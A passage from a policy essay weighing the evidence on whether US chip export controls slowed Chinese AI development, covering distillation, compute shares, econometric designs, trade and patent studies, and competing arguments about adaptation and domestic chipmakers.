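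Distillation, or copying American models' answers, is another influence, because it saves research as well as compute. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) reports that Chinese companies released no flagship model for about two months after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Many people took the pause as proof that Chinese progress depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 considers a direct counterexample. The company credits K3's improvement to its own changes in architecture. One model can't settle the dispute, since Moonshot may have got around the defences or used answers it had collected earlier. But to the extent that copying narrows the gap between Chinese and American models, the gap understates the burden of the controls. If American companies stop the copying, an analyst could easily attribute the resulting slowdown to the chip rules.

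Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. American companies would surely have spent more on chips than Chinese companies even without controls, so the controls account for only part of this sevenfold difference. The earlier conversion from cost to delay turns a sevenfold disadvantage in compute into a lag of about 13 months, which is longer than any of the gaps in the table. Copying and published research probably explain some of why the gaps are shorter. National totals are also a rough guide to what one laboratory can use, because they leave out rented chips and combine training with serving users.

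Talent and priorities affect the gap too, and some unrestricted American companies are further behind than Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December, according to Raschka. Mantell and Stewart say Google's October model brought the company closer to the leaders than it had been since February. Neither company needed a BIS licence to equip its data centres in the United States. A lag of a few months therefore doesn't prove that the controls work or that they fail.

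### What a fair comparison would need

A before-and-after comparison needs a stable measure that starts well before October 2022. Few Chinese language models from that time have comparable scores, and the tests have changed. SemiAnalysis, for example, uses different benchmarks for different eras of open-weight models. The start of the "after" period is also unclear, because Chinese companies had stocks of A100s, could buy H800s until October 2023, and could rent better chips abroad until November 2026.

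A control group would deal with changes that affect everyone, such as better training methods. Economists call the calculation difference-in-differences:

effect = change in the restricted group − change in the unrestricted group

Suppose Chinese developers go from nine months behind to four, while similar developers elsewhere, with free access to chips, go from nine to two. The estimated effect of the controls is (4 − 9) − (2 − 9), or two extra months of delay, even though the Chinese gap shrank by more than half. This estimate depends on the assumption that both gaps would have changed by the same amount without the controls.

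No other country has developers who match China's in number, skill and funding and who also trailed the Americans in 2022. Comparisons within China look more promising. An analyst could compare companies that stockpiled chips before the first rule with companies that didn't, or fields that need enormous training runs with fields that need only a few dozen chips. The November 2026 rule allows another comparison, because it hit companies that rent chips abroad much harder than companies that own them. If the renters' releases slow down over the next year and the owners' don't, that would be fairly good evidence that the rule slowed the renters. The evidence would be stronger if someone chose the two groups and the measure before the results are in.

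A company that loses its rented chips may outbid others for domestic ones, hurting the supposedly unaffected companies too. The comparison would then show little difference between the groups, even though both were worse off.

### What economists have found with such designs

Economists have used these methods on trade, patents and share prices, which have better records than AI models do. Their results are mostly about American companies.

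*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. A revised version, *Securing Technological Leadership?*, reports that these suppliers stopped selling to the restricted customers, as the government intended, but struggled to find replacements at home or in friendly countries. Their market value fell by $130 billion, and their employment and bank lending also fell. Crosignani and colleagues conclude that the controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect.

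The $130 billion is a change in what investors thought the companies were worth, so it includes profits they expected the companies to lose many years ahead. It isn't an annual loss and can't be added to figures for lost sales. Investors may also have been wrong, as anyone who marked down Nvidia over its Chinese business before the AI boom would have been.

*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications in technologies under American restrictions with those in unrestricted ones, before and after the policy. American companies' applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in the restricted technologies relative to the unrestricted ones. Applications in China from other groups, including Chinese companies, did not fall significantly. Chinese applications abroad did fall, perhaps because companies that had relied on the American market had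 less reason to innovate. But patent applications reflect decisions about where to seek legal protection, and a company may stop filing in a hostile market without inventing any less.

Fukao, Hayakawa and colleagues matched controlled products to detailed customs codes and compared the fall in American exports to China with the change in exports to other countries from 2017 to 2021. They found no evidence that the controls had the effect they expected. This may be because a licence requirement isn't a ban, or because customs codes mix controlled goods with others. The study period also ends before the first AI chip rule, so the result is more useful as a caution about the method than as evidence about GPUs.

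None of these studies estimates how much better or worse Chinese AI would be without the controls, but they do make the controls hard to defend on commercial grounds. *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, which models when a country gains by restricting exports on its own, finds that a government that cares only about consumption has no motive for controls, so the motive has to come from the weight a government puts on national security.

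### The case that higher costs preserve a lead

Grunewald argues that controls can protect an American lead by making compute more expensive for China, even if many chips get through. This could be true even if Chinese models are good. The United States has seven times as much new compute as China, so American developers can try more ideas, train larger models and run many more copies of them. If AI does an increasing share of research and office work, the number of copies may matter as much as the quality of each. Moonshot is a small example. It has an excellent model but has closed its subscription list because it has too few chips to serve more customers.

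The historian Chris Miller emphasizes toolmaking. A Chinese company can design a good AI chip, but making it takes machines that only a few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States can build to the highest standard. Those machines are bulky, need constant servicing and sell in small numbers, so they are much harder to smuggle than GPUs. SMIC's low yields and Huawei's shortage of fast memory suggest that the controls on these machines constrain Chinese companies more than the controls on finished chips do.

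The argument that the controls slowed Chinese AI is weakest on how much of the American lead in compute they caused. Before November 2026, chip rents in China were often close to American ones, and a B300 server cost only about 20 percent more in China in late 2025. Prices in late 2026 are better evidence for the controls, but they are too recent to have affected any model in the table above.

### The case that developers adapt faster than rules change

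*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) is the best-known statement of this view. Gupta and colleagues examined Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China freely. The training code shows that Tencent made do with these chips by building the model from many sub-networks, using a compact 16-bit number format, and splitting the model's data across many linked chips. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software has eroded the advantage the controls were supposed to create, and that further limits on hardware won't be enough to hold back Chinese AI.

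Several of their expectations have held up. They predicted that chipmakers would keep designing products just below each new threshold and that Chinese companies would keep buying them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that the rules allow. They also thought software would be the biggest hurdle for Chinese chips, which fits DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS has been slow, as they expected. It took a year to close the loophole that let Nvidia sell the H800, and Chinese companies abroad could still rent restricted chips three years after BIS limited their purchases of them.

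The evidence from Hunyuan-Large is weaker than it looks. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 offers three quarters of the H100's performance, but its peak arithmetic speed is only about a sixth of the H100's, and Chinese buyers paid about three times as much per H100e as an actual H100 cost. Tencent therefore showed that a rich company can train a good model on poor chips if it buys enough of them, and that extra expense is the friction the controls create. The models that Hunyuan-Large matched, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were also open-weight and well behind the best closed models.

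American developers can use the same software techniques as Chinese developers, so a method that halves the compute needed for a model helps both sides. It lets China reach a given level of ability sooner, but doesn't by itself close the gap. Chinese developers seem to be unusually economical. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but that comparison uses the prices DeepSeek charged, and the company has discounted heavily at times.

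### The case that controls build up Chinese chipmakers

*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, sets out the commercial objection to export controls. Chip design is expensive, and companies fund the next generation with sales of the current one. Controls take sales from American companies and give their rivals guaranteed customers, and so more money for research. ITIF used a model to estimate that a complete break with China would cost American semiconductor companies about $77 billion in sales in the first year.

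That is a hypothetical loss across all types of chip, far more than the AI rules cover. In the model, most of the lost sales go to companies outside China. South Korean companies gain about $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion, Japanese ones $12 billion and mainland Chinese ones $9 billion, or about 12 percent of what American companies lose. The loss would be a serious cost to the United States, but it would do little in the first year to build up Chinese chipmakers.

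Nvidia has so far fared better than the model projected. In the year to January 2025, customers headquartered in China provided 19 percent of its revenue. In the quarter to July 2026, licensed H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue, but its data-centre revenue for that quarter equalled two thirds of its total revenue for the whole earlier year. While buyers elsewhere are waiting months for chips, Nvidia can sell them whatever China doesn't take. ITIF's argument would be much stronger in a slump, when Nvidia would struggle to find other buyers for those chips.

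In 2022 Chinese developers bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia, so the move to domestic suppliers has been large, though how large depends on what the analyst counts. The table uses the chip counts given earlier, in H100e. Its 2026 rows leave out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

| What is counted | Foreign chips | Chinese chips | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
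| All chips in China, end of 2025 | 912,000 | 904,000 | 50 percent |
| The same without smuggled chips | 460,000 | 904,000 | 66 percent |
| New in 2026, with licensed H200s only | up to 110,000 | 760,000 to 880,000 | at least 87 percent |
| New in 2026, with Nvidia's weaker cards on order | up to 560,000 | 760,000 to 880,000 | at least 58 percent |

These shares support ITIF's prediction that Chinese makers would take over the home market. They are much weaker evidence that the controls made those makers stronger, because a ban on foreign chips would raise their share to 100 percent even if they made no more chips than before. Beijing also caused much of the shift in 2026 by keeping out H200s that Washington was licensing. ITIF's supporters could reply that Beijing would never have pushed so hard for domestic chips if the United States hadn't first shown that it would cut off foreign ones.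 That seems plausible, but China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so some of the push would have come anyway.

Output is a better test than market share. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.9 times as many Ascend chips in 2026 as in 2025. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI compute added worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so Huawei is losing ground even though it is growing fast.

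### Two years or ten

An export control can at first leave Chinese companies with less compute than they would have had without it, and later with more. In a hypothetical example, the compute they would have bought without controls is set at 100 in every year. The controls cut foreign supply to 40, while domestic supply starts at 10 and then grows at a steady rate relative to that baseline.

| Year | Domestic supply gains 10 percent a year | Gains 30 percent a year |
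|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 51 | 53 |
| 5 | 55 | 69 |
| 8 | 59 | 103 |
| 10 | 64 | 146 |

After two years, the controls have roughly halved Chinese compute in both cases, so nobody could tell the two apart. After ten years, China has about a third less compute than it would have had without them in the first case, and almost 50% more in the second, where it also has an industry that sells chips to the rest of the world.

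The three camps look at different parts of this table. Gupta and colleagues focus on the months between a new rule and the next workaround. People who want to preserve a lead care mostly about the first few rows. They expect the most important advances soon and think whoever makes them first may be able to stay ahead, in which case a rival that catches up in year eight is too late. ITIF focuses on the last rows, by which time the health of American chipmakers will depend on a decade of sales and research. Someone who expects AI to develop gradually over several decades has good reason to side with ITIF, even if they accept every estimate of how much the controls hurt China in 2026.

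So far the Chinese industry looks closer to the slow case, or worse, since Huawei's output has grown more slowly than the world's. But if CXMT learns to produce advanced memory in volume, Huawei's main bottleneck would ease and China's domestic supply could grow several-fold within a year or two. The ten-year result therefore depends less on how many Nvidia chips reach China than on whether China can get, or learn to build, the machines that make memory and processors.
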